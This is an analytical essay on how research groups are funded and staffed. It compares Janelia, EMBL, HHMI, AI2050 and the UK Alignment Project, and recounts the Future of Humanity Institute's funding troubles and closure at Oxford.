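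HHMI had an endowment of $16 billion when Janelia opened, so lack of money does not explain the decision, and Rubin's stated reasons are scientific. He may be right about the fish. Several neuroscientists outside Janelia praised the choice, though one at the University of Washington called it a niche topic of uncertain value. The endowment protected the institute but did little for the subject studied by the people losing their laboratories.

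### EMBL's nine years

EMBL has had a fixed time limit for much longer. The *Alumni Impact Report 2017* (2017) lists "continuous staff turnover" among the principles of EMBL's culture, along with creativity and independence. Most EMBL group leaders are young and running a group for the first time.

According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, a search committee interviews candidates and recommends one. A committee of senior scientists and then the Scientific Advisory Committee must endorse the choice. The new leader signs a five-year contract that begins with six months of probation. The Scientific Advisory Committee later reviews the group's work. If the review is favourable, EMBL can extend the contract, but the leader must leave after nine years at most, even if the group is doing well.

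The external review seems unlikely to cut short an EMBL group leader's post. In 2018, EMBL told applicants for one post that it foresaw an extension to nine years, subject to external review, and Janelia's planners noted that EMBL almost always renewed. The planners' notes give no renewal rate and appear to date from the early 2000s, so the practice may have changed. If EMBL still almost always renews, a group leader there can plan for nine years with some confidence.

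About 15% of EMBL's group leaders had indefinite appointments when Janelia's planners looked at it. EMBL gave these only to people who took on administrative duties, such as running a research programme, and the director could end them with four years' notice. That is much longer than the year of salary the AAUP recommends for a dismissed professor, although a tenured professor is also entitled to a hearing and a reason.

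EMBL pays for the leader, a technician or equivalent, two doctoral students on average and a year of a postdoc's salary, which makes a group of roughly four or five people. It also pays for laboratory refurbishment and provides many shared services. Leaders may also win outside grants without EMBL reducing its own contribution. Such grants supply about a fifth of EMBL's income. According to Janelia's notes, the average mature group has about ten people, which suggests that a successful leader roughly doubles the core group with outside money and fellowships. If those grants run out, the group shrinks but survives. Raising outside money also gives the leader the fundraising record that Janelia's departing scientists lack.

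The nine-year maximum also applies to some staff who are not group leaders. *Digital detective*, a job advertisement from EMBO, a neighbouring organisation that employs people through EMBL, offers a three-year contract that can be extended to nine years at most. A leader who depends on one exceptional engineer may therefore lose that person partway through the work. At Janelia, by contrast, there are many long-term staff scientists, although no post is permanent. In 2019, three-quarters of its researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders.

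Janelia's planners also studied two American laboratories that employ senior biologists without tenure. Their terms show how much the post can vary.

| Institute | Length of post | Outside money | Size of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's embryology department | Five years, renewable at the director's discretion | About half of funding | Up to eight besides the leader |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | Rolling five years for full professors | About 80% of funding | Two to 20 |
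| EMBL | Five years, then up to four more | Allowed on top of core funding | Core money for four or five; about ten when mature |
| Janelia in 2013 | Six years, then a review every five | Not allowed | Up to six besides the leader |
| Janelia in 2025 | Up to ten years, with a review at five | Not allowed | Two paid scientists, then four |

Cold Spring Harbor's rolling contract is worth considering for senior posts. A professor always has five years left until the director makes a final five-year appointment, which can happen at any time. An EMBL leader starts with nine years, if the review goes well, but has only one left at the end of the eighth year. The rolling contract therefore suits someone who wants to keep starting long projects. However, it is expensive to guarantee, and professors at Cold Spring Harbor still have to find most of their group's budget elsewhere.

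### The case for making leaders leave

The simplest argument for turnover is that it gives younger scientists far more chances to run a group. An institute with 45 group-leader posts and a nine-year limit has an average of five openings a year. If its leaders stayed for 30 years, it would have an average of 1.5. The limit also lets the institute enter new subjects without waiting for anyone to retire.

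Turnover may also make colleagues more willing to help each other. Janelia's notes report a belief that rivalry falls when nearly everyone must leave after the same number of years, however their work is judged. This is plausible because colleagues aren't competing for permanent posts. But the effect depends on treating people alike. Janelia's transfer ticket brought back some of the rivalry because leaders had to compete for it, and many needed it at the same time.

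The Nordic EMBL Partnership runs institutes at universities in Helsinki, Oslo, Umeå and Aarhus, with posts of five years plus four. Its paper *The benefits of the "EMBL group leader model"* (2020) argues that a university can justify unusually good resources for a post because it has not committed itself for life. It can also close outdated areas and keep control of its future spending. These all benefit the employer, but some disadvantage the scientist. The paper adds that nine years offers stability at an age when leaders are starting families. Nine years is more stable than a three-year grant, but a leader who arrives with a new baby will have to look for work in another city, and perhaps another country, while the child is at primary school.

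The only drawback it mentions is that group leaders have weaker formal ties to teaching, which it says they make up for by volunteering. It was written to promote the model, so its omission of other drawbacks is not evidence that there are none.

Another argument is that people who leave take what they have learned with them. Cech hoped that former Janelia scientists would act as "ambassadors" for its instruments and methods when they returned to universities. Tony Hyman was a group leader and visiting senior scientist at EMBL from 1993 to 1999 and has now returned as its Director General. The Nordic partnership cites Emmanuelle Charpentier, a group leader at Umeå who helped to develop CRISPR gene editing. It says that leaders typically move on to professorships, directorships, start-ups or industry, but it gives no numbers, and the careers of two distinguished scientists don't show what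 most group leaders do after leaving.

Better figures exist for the people whom EMBL's groups trained. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* traced 2,284 former doctoral students and postdocs. Of these, 539 (about 24%) had led an academic research group at some point, and 93.1% of those 539 still did. EMBL has clearly supplied many group leaders to other institutions, but its limit on group leaders' terms may have had little to do with this, since students and postdocs also leave laboratories with permanent heads. The figures also don't show how likely a group leader in her ninth year is to find another post.

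### The case for letting them stay

A fixed limit can force out a leader whose group is at its most productive. Rubin and O'Shea acknowledged the risk of giving up programmes that were known to work, and expected many scientists to want to keep working in an area they had helped to build. Under their scheme, these scientists could continue at another institution, but they would need to set up a laboratory again and might no longer work beside the toolmakers who had helped them.

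The limit also affects which projects a leader starts. HHMI built Janelia for questions that could not be answered within a normal grant of three to five years, and Rubin spoke of problems that might take 15 or 20. In *Janelia Farm staffing up*, Weir quoted a view from around the time Janelia opened that it might take five years to know whether a project was heading the right way and ten to know whether it had accomplished something. On that estimate, a leader with a ten-year maximum would have to leave just as the project's success or failure became clear.

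In practice leaders have even less time. At EMBL they spend the first year or so hiring and equipping the lab, and a doctoral student who needs four years and starts in the seventh year of the leader's contract will finish after the leader has left. Some leaders will therefore stop taking students and choose projects that produce papers before they apply for jobs. EMBL's sources do not measure how often this happens, but the incentive is obvious. The Janelia leader who spoke of experiments without papers described what happens to someone who ignores it.

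Janelia partly addresses this by separating long projects from any one leader. When a tool becomes too big for a small laboratory, Janelia can give it to a project team with its own manager and specialised staff. One such team was mapping the connections in the fruit fly's brain by 2019, and Texas Public Radio describes Janelia as famous for a 2024 project that led to a map of all 54.5 million connections. Such projects can continue when their leader changes, but this arrangement is less useful for research that depends on one person's judgement about what to try next.

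The case for permanent posts is stronger for senior people. EMBL mostly hires scientists who do not yet have tenure and will still be fairly young when they leave. Someone who gives up a tenured chair at 50 for a nine-year post will be looking for work at 59. Janelia partly recognised this with its two seven-year terms for senior leaders. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which works on AI, chose six-year terms.

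A known end date is still easier for researchers to deal with than a sudden change of plan. EMBL group leaders know from the day they sign when they must leave at the latest and can start applying elsewhere in their seventh year, whereas Janelia's rodent researchers learned their leaving date from an announcement.

### What Janelia's output can prove

Janelia claims one Nobel Prize winner, Eric Betzig in 2014, and eight group leaders in the US National Academy of Sciences, on a budget of $130 million a year. By 2019 other researchers had cited its three main papers on GCaMP, a family of sensors that light up when neurons are active, more than 3,600 times, and 1,500 laboratories had received its genetically modified flies. Outsiders could check most of these numbers, but the claim that the work would not have happened elsewhere in the same time rests on Rubin and O'Shea's confidence, and nobody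 can observe what 60 more HHMI investigators would have done with the money. Rubin and O'Shea conceded that the importance of the tools would take another decade to become clear, and that it would be difficult even then to compare Janelia with university laboratories.

Before 2019, Janelia could keep renewing group leaders' contracts, and its research areas had no end date. Betzig's prize and the success of GCaMP date from that period. They are some evidence for core funding, small groups and freedom from teaching, but little evidence about forced departure, because Janelia introduced its limits after those results and then closed the first two 15-year areas before either was half over.

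## Grants that follow the researcher: Howard Hughes, AI2050 and the Alignment Project

Outside Janelia, HHMI chooses university scientists on their records and pays them for seven years. The awards go to the scientists, not to a project or an institute, so they can choose what to study and drop a failing idea for a new one without asking anyone.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for a grant covering three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and strongly recommended that he drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. By his own account, he would have lost his funding if he had not had good data in time. In 1984 the reviewers told him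 they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tells this story to show what project grants can discourage, though such stories leave out scientists who took the same risk and lost their laboratories.

### The Howard Hughes terms

HHMI appoints its investigators for seven years and can renew the appointment any number of times. In 2024 it chose 26 investigators and promised each about $11 million over the seven years, according to Harvard Medical School. Nearly 1,000 people had applied, according to Caltech's *Two New Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigators Named*, so about 3% succeeded. ASCB, the American cell biologists' society, reported that the 19 investigators chosen in 2018 were the first to get seven years instead of five, with about $8 million each. Investigators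 chosen in 2021 got about $9 million each, according to Tenn's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced*.

HHMI becomes the investigator's employer and pays her full salary and benefits, while she keeps her faculty post and laboratory at the university. She must spend at least 75% of her working time on research, which leaves at most 25% for teaching and committees. HHMI also pays the university for the space she uses. The McGovern Institute (2024), a brain research institute at MIT, described the money as completely discretionary.

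Eleven million dollars over seven years is almost $1.6 million a year, enough to pay for Varga's hypothetical group, at $900,000 a year, and for Varga herself. But she could not have applied, because HHMI supports only biology and biomedicine. In the last competition, applicants also needed a tenured or tenure-track post, or the equivalent, at an eligible American institution, according to UH Foundation, a university fundraising body. HHMI now asks that applicants have started their first independent faculty post at least seven years ago. It says only that the next competition will open within five years.

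When a term ends, a panel assesses the investigator's work and HHMI's scientific leaders decide whether to renew, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. An investigator who isn't renewed normally gets two more years at full salary and with the same laboratory budget, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, so she can look for other grants without first dismissing anyone. If she is ready to leave with at least nine months left, HHMI can give her university up to $1.5 million of the remaining money for her research. HHMI won't do this if she is leaving for a company or institution that its rules don't allow.

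An investigator who has already passed two reviews can skip the next one and ask for a final five years. The choice is binding. If she takes the review and passes, she gets seven years plus at least two of phase-out; if she fails, she gets only two years. The review gives her more years on average if her chance of passing is above 43%, but many people close to retirement would presumably still take the guaranteed five years.

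The award can move with its holder, but only to another institution that has an agreement with HHMI, and only if HHMI approves. A biologist who left to found her own non-profit would have to give up the award unless HHMI accepted the new organisation as a host. HHMI's *Laboratory Head Transfers* sets no limit on the number of moves for personal, family or medical reasons. According to Azoulay and colleagues, HHMI used to make investigators resign if they wanted to move during their first appointment, because it feared that universities would start bidding for them.

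Her staff have less security than she does. HHMI employs people at will, so it can dismiss them at any time unless it has agreed otherwise in writing.

### How HHMI's choices turned out

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether these terms change what scientists do. They followed 73 biologists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. The prizewinners worked in similar fields and had also impressed expert juries. But their prizes were small, one-time grants, so the winners still depended on NIH grants. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, averaged $225,000 a year before overheads in 2007, and paid for a specified project.

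HHMI had not chosen its investigators at random, so the economists could not simply compare averages. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, type of laboratory and years of experience. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too good to match with any prizewinner's, and 45 prizewinners with very little chance of an appointment. That left 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as greater ambition among the HHMI scientists.

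By this method, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. The two groups performed similarly for the first three years, so a funder that judged the HHMI investigators at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit. They pulled ahead only after four or five years.

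The HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign of riskier research, but the investigators also published 39% more papers overall, which would produce more weak ones even without extra risk. The two percentages come from different methods, so this comparison is rough. The subjects of the papers are better evidence of a change in behaviour. The overlap between the keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointment date was about 10% lower for HHMI investigators than for prizewinners.

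HHMI's first review was fairly lenient, ending 15.5% of appointments, while the second ended 28% of the remainder. An investigator's recent papers helped predict the result of the second review but not the first. This fits a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, that people explore new ideas when an employer tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

### Separating length from everything else

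HHMI gave its investigators longer appointments, more money, permission to change subject, detailed advice from reviewers and the prestige of its name. These advantages came together, so the study measures their combined effect. HHMI set the length of first appointments by rank, from three years for assistant professors to seven for full professors, so the effect of the extra years can't be separated from that of seniority.

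More money could explain much of the result. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, because a second million dollars would then buy fewer good ideas than the first. They also point out that money alone would not obviously explain why the scientists changed subject. That is reasonable, though a scientist with a bigger budget can afford a side project that leads to a new subject.

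Prestige seems to matter less. If the HHMI name itself attracted citations, a scientist's old papers should also have been cited more often after her appointment. Azoulay and other colleagues tested this in a separate study and found only a very modest effect.

Selection is harder to rule out, because the weighting corrects only for differences that the economists could measure. HHMI's jury may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. Universities nominated the candidates at that time, so adventurous scientists couldn't put themselves forward, but the jury still chose among the nominees. The HHMI name may also have attracted talented students, who would have written good papers. The 73 investigators trained an average of 1.1 future prizewinners each, compared with 0.2 for the control group.

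The study therefore supports copying the whole HHMI package for people of similar standing, but it gives much weaker support for extending an ordinary project grant from three years to seven without changing its other rules.

### What professors would pay for more time

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used hypothetical grants to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its amount. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American institutions and analysed the answers of 4,175, in fields from engineering to history. Of these, 59% had tenure.

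Each professor first imagined receiving an unexpected grant. The survey randomly set the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. From a list of five changes the grant would allow, the professor then chose the two most important. The list included working faster, taking riskier projects and moving into less familiar subjects. With a longer grant, professors cared less about speed, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks. A realistic change of 15–30% in a grant's design altered the share of professors choosing a given option by only one or two percentage points.

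The second experiment measured how professors valued a grant's length. An imaginary donor offered a shorter grant of a stated amount or a longer one, and the professor named the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. Neither grant could be extended, and unspent money was lost. The shorter grant averaged $782,000 over three and a half years, and the average professor wanted $607,000 for eight years.

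Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant depends on its amount (A) and its duration in years (D) in the following way:

value = constant × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

The exponent γ measures how much weight professors give to money. If it were 1, they would not care about duration. Their answers implied a γ of 0.77, so a 1% increase in money was worth more than three times as much to them as a 1% increase in duration. At the average grant, professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the money, for one more year. By the same formula, $1 million over three years is worth as much to them as about $810,000 over six.

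The NIH has offered scientists a similar trade with real money. A scheme it introduced in 2015 gave them grants that lasted roughly 30% longer but were worth 10–20% less in total. Some welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

These results seem to weaken the case for longer grants, but the professors already had jobs. Their average salary was about $157,000, of which only about $25,000 was soft money, so most of it would continue after a grant ended. A researcher at a non-profit could lose her whole income, so one might expect her to give up far more grant money for another year. The survey doesn't support that guess, since professors who drew more of their pay from grants put more weight on the amount. But few of them were in her position, and the choices were hypothetical. Only about 3% of those emailed responded, although their grants and publications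 were similar to those of professors who didn't.

The result about tenure is more worrying for people outside universities. If long grants encourage risk-taking only in researchers who already have secure jobs, funders that want bold work from those who don't will have to provide some of that security themselves.

### AI2050

AI2050 is the closest equivalent to an HHMI award for AI researchers. The programme began in 2022 and is now part of Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Sciences (2025) named seven senior and 21 early-career fellows in November 2025 and made more than $18 million available to them over three years. That averages about $640,000 each, or about $210,000 a year. Another six senior and 22 early-career fellows followed in 2026, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

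Senior fellows probably get more than the average. In 2024, when the awards lasted two years, Schmidt Sciences (2024) offered up to $12 million to 25 fellows. The 19 early-career fellows could each receive up to $300,000, according to Stony Brook University's *Second Cohort of AI2050 Senior Fellows Named By Schmidt Futures*. If they all got the full amount, about $1 million was left for each of the six senior fellows. That is about $500,000 a year, or about a third of what HHMI pays.

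Researchers can't apply for an AI2050 fellowship because, according to Schmidt Sciences, both kinds of fellow come from closed nominations. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company therefore can't plan on getting one. The programme aims to help AI benefit humanity by 2050, and safety is only part of that. In 2025, one senior fellow planned to develop AI tools that write computer code and prove it secure, but others proposed an AI chemist and a system for historical reasoning.

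Nearly all AI2050 fellows are professors. An exception is Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, who became an early-career fellow in 2025. Shirley Ho, a senior fellow, is a senior research scientist at the Flatiron Institute, according to the Simons Foundation's *CCA Senior Research Scientist Shirley Ho Named an AI2050 Senior Fellow* (2025), though she is also a professor at New York University. The programme is evidently open to people whose main employer is not a university, but Gleave and Ho both had an employer.

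In its 2025 announcement, Schmidt Sciences did not mention renewal or say whether fellows could use the award for their own salaries, but it did let them apply for extra money for computing and joint projects. The programme may not be permanent. Schmidt Sciences says the funding comes from $125 million that the Schmidts committed over five years. If those years began in 2022, they end in 2027, before a three-year award from the 2026 round would finish.

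### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is more directly about safety. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By the end of the first round, it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The winners included group leaders at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

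The money comes from an unusual mix of public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence the choice of projects. A researcher like Brundage, who left OpenAI partly to be seen as independent of the industry, might still hesitate to take a grant.

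The Alignment Project gives project grants, though researchers may consider it alongside HHMI and AI2050. The rules in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* required the applicant to be an academic institution, a non-profit or a company, so a researcher without an organisation could not apply in her own name. A researcher who changed employers during the grant would presumably have to persuade both the funder and her old employer to let it move.

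The process was quick by academic standards. Applications opened on 30 July 2025, and short proposals were due on 10 September. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full application with help from an assigned adviser, and AISI promised decisions by 19 November. Winners could get computing credits and advice from AISI's alignment team.

The notice set no standard project length and included nothing about renewal. Applicants had to submit a breakdown of costs, but the notice had no general rule on whether this could include the group leader's salary. AISI has since closed the fund to applications. It expects to offer other academic grants but says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so group leaders who won money in the first round can't count on a second round.

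| | HHMI investigator | AI2050 senior fellow | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven years | Three years | No standard length announced |
| Amount | About $11 million | Perhaps $1 million in 2024, over two years | £50,000 to £1 million per project |
| Renewal | Any number of times, after review | None announced | None announced |
| Holder's salary | HHMI pays all of it | No rule announced | No general rule announced |
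| After a failed review or the end of the grant | Normally two more years of salary and budget | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| Institution needed | Yes, with a faculty post or equivalent | Fellows in practice have one | Yes; the institution applies |

### Researchers with no permanent employer

Neither of the AI schemes is likely to fund a senior researcher and her group on its own. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the largest Alignment Project grant is worth about $1.3 million, which would pay for Varga's group for 18 months but leave nothing for Varga's own salary. The grant would be a useful addition to a professor's resources, but someone who has just left a company would have to find several grants, each with its own end date.

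Some personal awards are open to people with no employer. The MacArthur Foundation gives its fellows $800,000 over five years to spend as they please, and they include artists and writers as well as professors (Boston 25 News, *The MacArthur Foundation’s ‘genius’ fellows*, 2026). That is $160,000 a year, enough for one person to live on but not to hire a team. The foundation doesn't take applications.

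A larger award of this kind could protect a researcher if her institute closed, because she could take the award elsewhere. Her new employer would gain a funded group, much as universities gain from scientists who leave Janelia. The award would also give her some bargaining power with her current employer, because a director who wanted to change her topic would risk losing both her and the money.

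The AI safety field could probably afford such a scheme. Twenty awards on HHMI's scale would cost about $31 million a year, and Coefficient Giving alone was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Committing for seven years would be a bigger change for Coefficient Giving than spending that much, since even its large grant to Epoch AI lasts only three years. HHMI can make such long commitments because it has an endowment. Not knowing which safety problems will matter in 2033 might also deter funders. This is a good reason not to fund a seven-year project, but a weaker reason not to make a personal award, because the researcher can change topic as the field changes.

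Reviews would limit the funder's risk. *Designing Scientific Grants*, an overview of research on grants by Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), emphasises the value of releasing money in stages. But a researcher with no tenured job to return to could lose both her income and her group at each review, so HHMI's two-year phase-out would be worth more to her than to most of the biologists who now have it. It would also be cheap. Two extra years cost about $3.1 million for each person who fails. If 15.5% failed the first review, as in the 1990s, the phase-out would add an average of about $490,000, or 4%, to the cost of each seven-year award.

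## The Future of Humanity Institute: fixed-term posts inside a university

A research group with a willing funder can still lose its staff if someone else controls their contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. It closed in April 2024, after 19 years, with much of its largest grant unspent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI to study large questions about humanity's future, such as what might cause human extinction. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and AI became one of its main subjects. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, wrote the fullest history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), but he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity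 Institute*, drew on interviews with former staff, some of whom criticised how Bostrom ran the institute.

### Living from grant to grant

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of the gift started FHI and was enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers.

By Sandberg's figures, the school that Martin's gift supported, now the Oxford Martin School, paid FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, for work on future technology. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors had given at least £760,000 by 2016. He puts the shares of funding up to 2016 at 60% from the Martin School and 20% each from Amlin and private donors. Those percentages leave out several research grants he mentions elsewhere, including a European Union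 project and $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. Excluding these grants, FHI had a little under £400,000 a year.

The shortage of money affected what people studied. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid for research on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and FHI staff wrote the papers they had promised while trying to keep some time for questions they cared about more. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers might all fail together because they relied on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg calls this work useful but not a natural fit, though according to Ough he enjoyed it. FHI also had to appoint people whose papers other academics would recognise, partly because members of outside faculties sat on its appointment panels.

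In a comment from those years that Sandberg reprints, the writer blamed FHI's scattered research on a lack of unrestricted money and guaranteed future funding. FHI had to apply for academic grants, which committed it to less relevant work. The writer feared that this work would put off private donors and leave FHI even more dependent on academic grants. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, a remarkable number for such a small group, but Sandberg thinks FHI may have done a fair amount of this research mainly to satisfy funders.

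### The large grants

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of very capable AI, came out in 2014 and made FHI much easier to fund. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, became its most important backer. In 2017 it recommended £1.6 million of general support, which FHI planned to use mainly for reserves and new staff (Open Philanthropy, 2017). FHI explained that unrestricted reserves would make it less dependent on large academic grants, so it could hire the best people more flexibly.

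The next award was eight times as big. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes a package of up to £13.4 million over three years from July 2018. It was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy committed only £6 million at the start, and the rest depended on FHI hiring people.

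Sandberg remembers this funding as generous and unrestricted. It was freer than Amlin's money, but Open Philanthropy intended the largest parts for a training programme, research on biological risks and research on AI governance (how governments and companies should control AI). A hiring condition is reasonable, since a funder should not have to pay salaries for unfilled posts, and Resolution's grant has a similar one. But FHI could not meet the condition alone, because its staff were university employees and the faculty had to process each appointment.

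The arrangement worked for a while. Researchers could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy, and teams formed to work on biological risks, population ethics and AI governance. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising junior researchers two-year posts. FHI did not require anyone to teach. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

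The leaders of these teams had less independence than a group leader at Janelia. They could choose a research direction, but they needed the faculty's help to hire anyone or spend a grant. Sandberg writes that FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines outside the philosophy faculty. A senior computer scientist would therefore have had trouble joining, even though FHI had plenty of money for AI safety.

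By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million of the package. At the exchange rates of the time, that left more than a quarter of the maximum uncommitted. FHI also could not spend everything it had received. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent, though he gives no figure. He blames first the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and then its refusal to allow any.

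### The freeze

The faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money in 2020, according to FHI's closing statement. Ough reports that the hiring freeze began late that year, came as a shock to FHI, and was sometimes relaxed after negotiation. The fundraising ban must have had exceptions too, since in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years, through the university, for FHI's programmes for junior researchers.

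FHI now had money for staff but could not appoint them, the opposite of the problem facing Varga, the invented professor with a secure post and no money for staff.

A hiring freeze is especially damaging when posts are short. If 40 people have contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts expire in an average year. Some holders will leave even if the institute offers them an extension, and the freeze prevents it from replacing them. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to the size it was in 2017, before the large award. Part of this decline occurred because its AI governance team became a separate organisation in 2021.

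Even when FHI found funding, the money was slow to reach the people who needed it. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, the researcher Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, found a philanthropic funder willing to pay to expand it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

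FHI's staff considered several ways out: giving the management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. Although Open Philanthropy was a large funder, it evidently had little influence over Oxford, which did not depend on its money.

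### Who was responsible

FHI's staff believed that the faculty was trying to throttle their work. Oxford has not answered that charge in any detail. It gave Ough its existing statement on the closure, in which it said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". It also acknowledged FHI's contribution to its field. The chair of the faculty declined to comment.

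Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This explanation has some merit, because the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. A faculty that makes a few permanent appointments a year would struggle with dozens of short contracts. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through an outside charity, but the charity couldn't issue Oxford contracts.

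FHI had also made itself difficult to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticised people for travelling without risk assessments and for using the wrong email service. Once, the faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a visitor's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. These were trivial offences, but they lost FHI goodwill. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter arguing that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university and that the institute had suffered for it. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom says this set FHI back by about a year.

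Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how others at Oxford would take its messages. The faculty and the institute also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as easier for other academics to understand.

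In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and used a racial slur, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues, and while he was away the university would not discuss FHI's future with the institute's staff. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. He says the university assured him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

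Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known researchers, called its closure "over-determined", and the evidence supports him. Either the faculty's slow administration or FHI's neglect of its relationship with the faculty would have caused serious trouble on its own. Dislike of the subject is a less likely explanation. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff.

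The staff had anticipated some of these problems in 2019, when they listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. At that point the researchers could have left together, with a funder still keen to pay for them.

### How the posts ended

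In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had been there since 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. HHMI normally allows two years for a phase-out, but FHI's staff had a few months between the decision and the closure, and Hammond, at least, seems not to have known for most of that time.

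Most of the senior researchers continued similar work elsewhere. According to Ough, Ord joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no formal link to the university, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm, an independent institute that seems likely to let him work on a similarly broad range of subjects. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two AI safety researchers hired in 2011 and 2012, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Bostrom said he had had enough of academia.

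Most of the junior researchers had already left, and Sandberg regards their loss during the freeze as especially damaging. Many now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but they are no longer a group. A senior researcher who had spent years assembling such a team would have had to start again.

### Short contracts as a trial

Drawing on FHI's history, Sandberg writes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of money, because researchers need stability to work on a subject before it becomes fashionable. He also recommends contracts of two or three years, which seems to conflict with that need for stability. Dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so FHI could take a chance on an unusual candidate only if the post had a fixed end date. Sandberg guesses that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people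 it hired.

The first lesson is about the institute's security and choice of topic, and the second is about the security of one person's salary. An institute with ten years of money can still hire people for two years at a time. These short posts work better as a trial when the institute has long-term funding. If its money runs out after three years, the director may have to let a good researcher go along with the disappointing ones, and cannot promise her anything for doing well.

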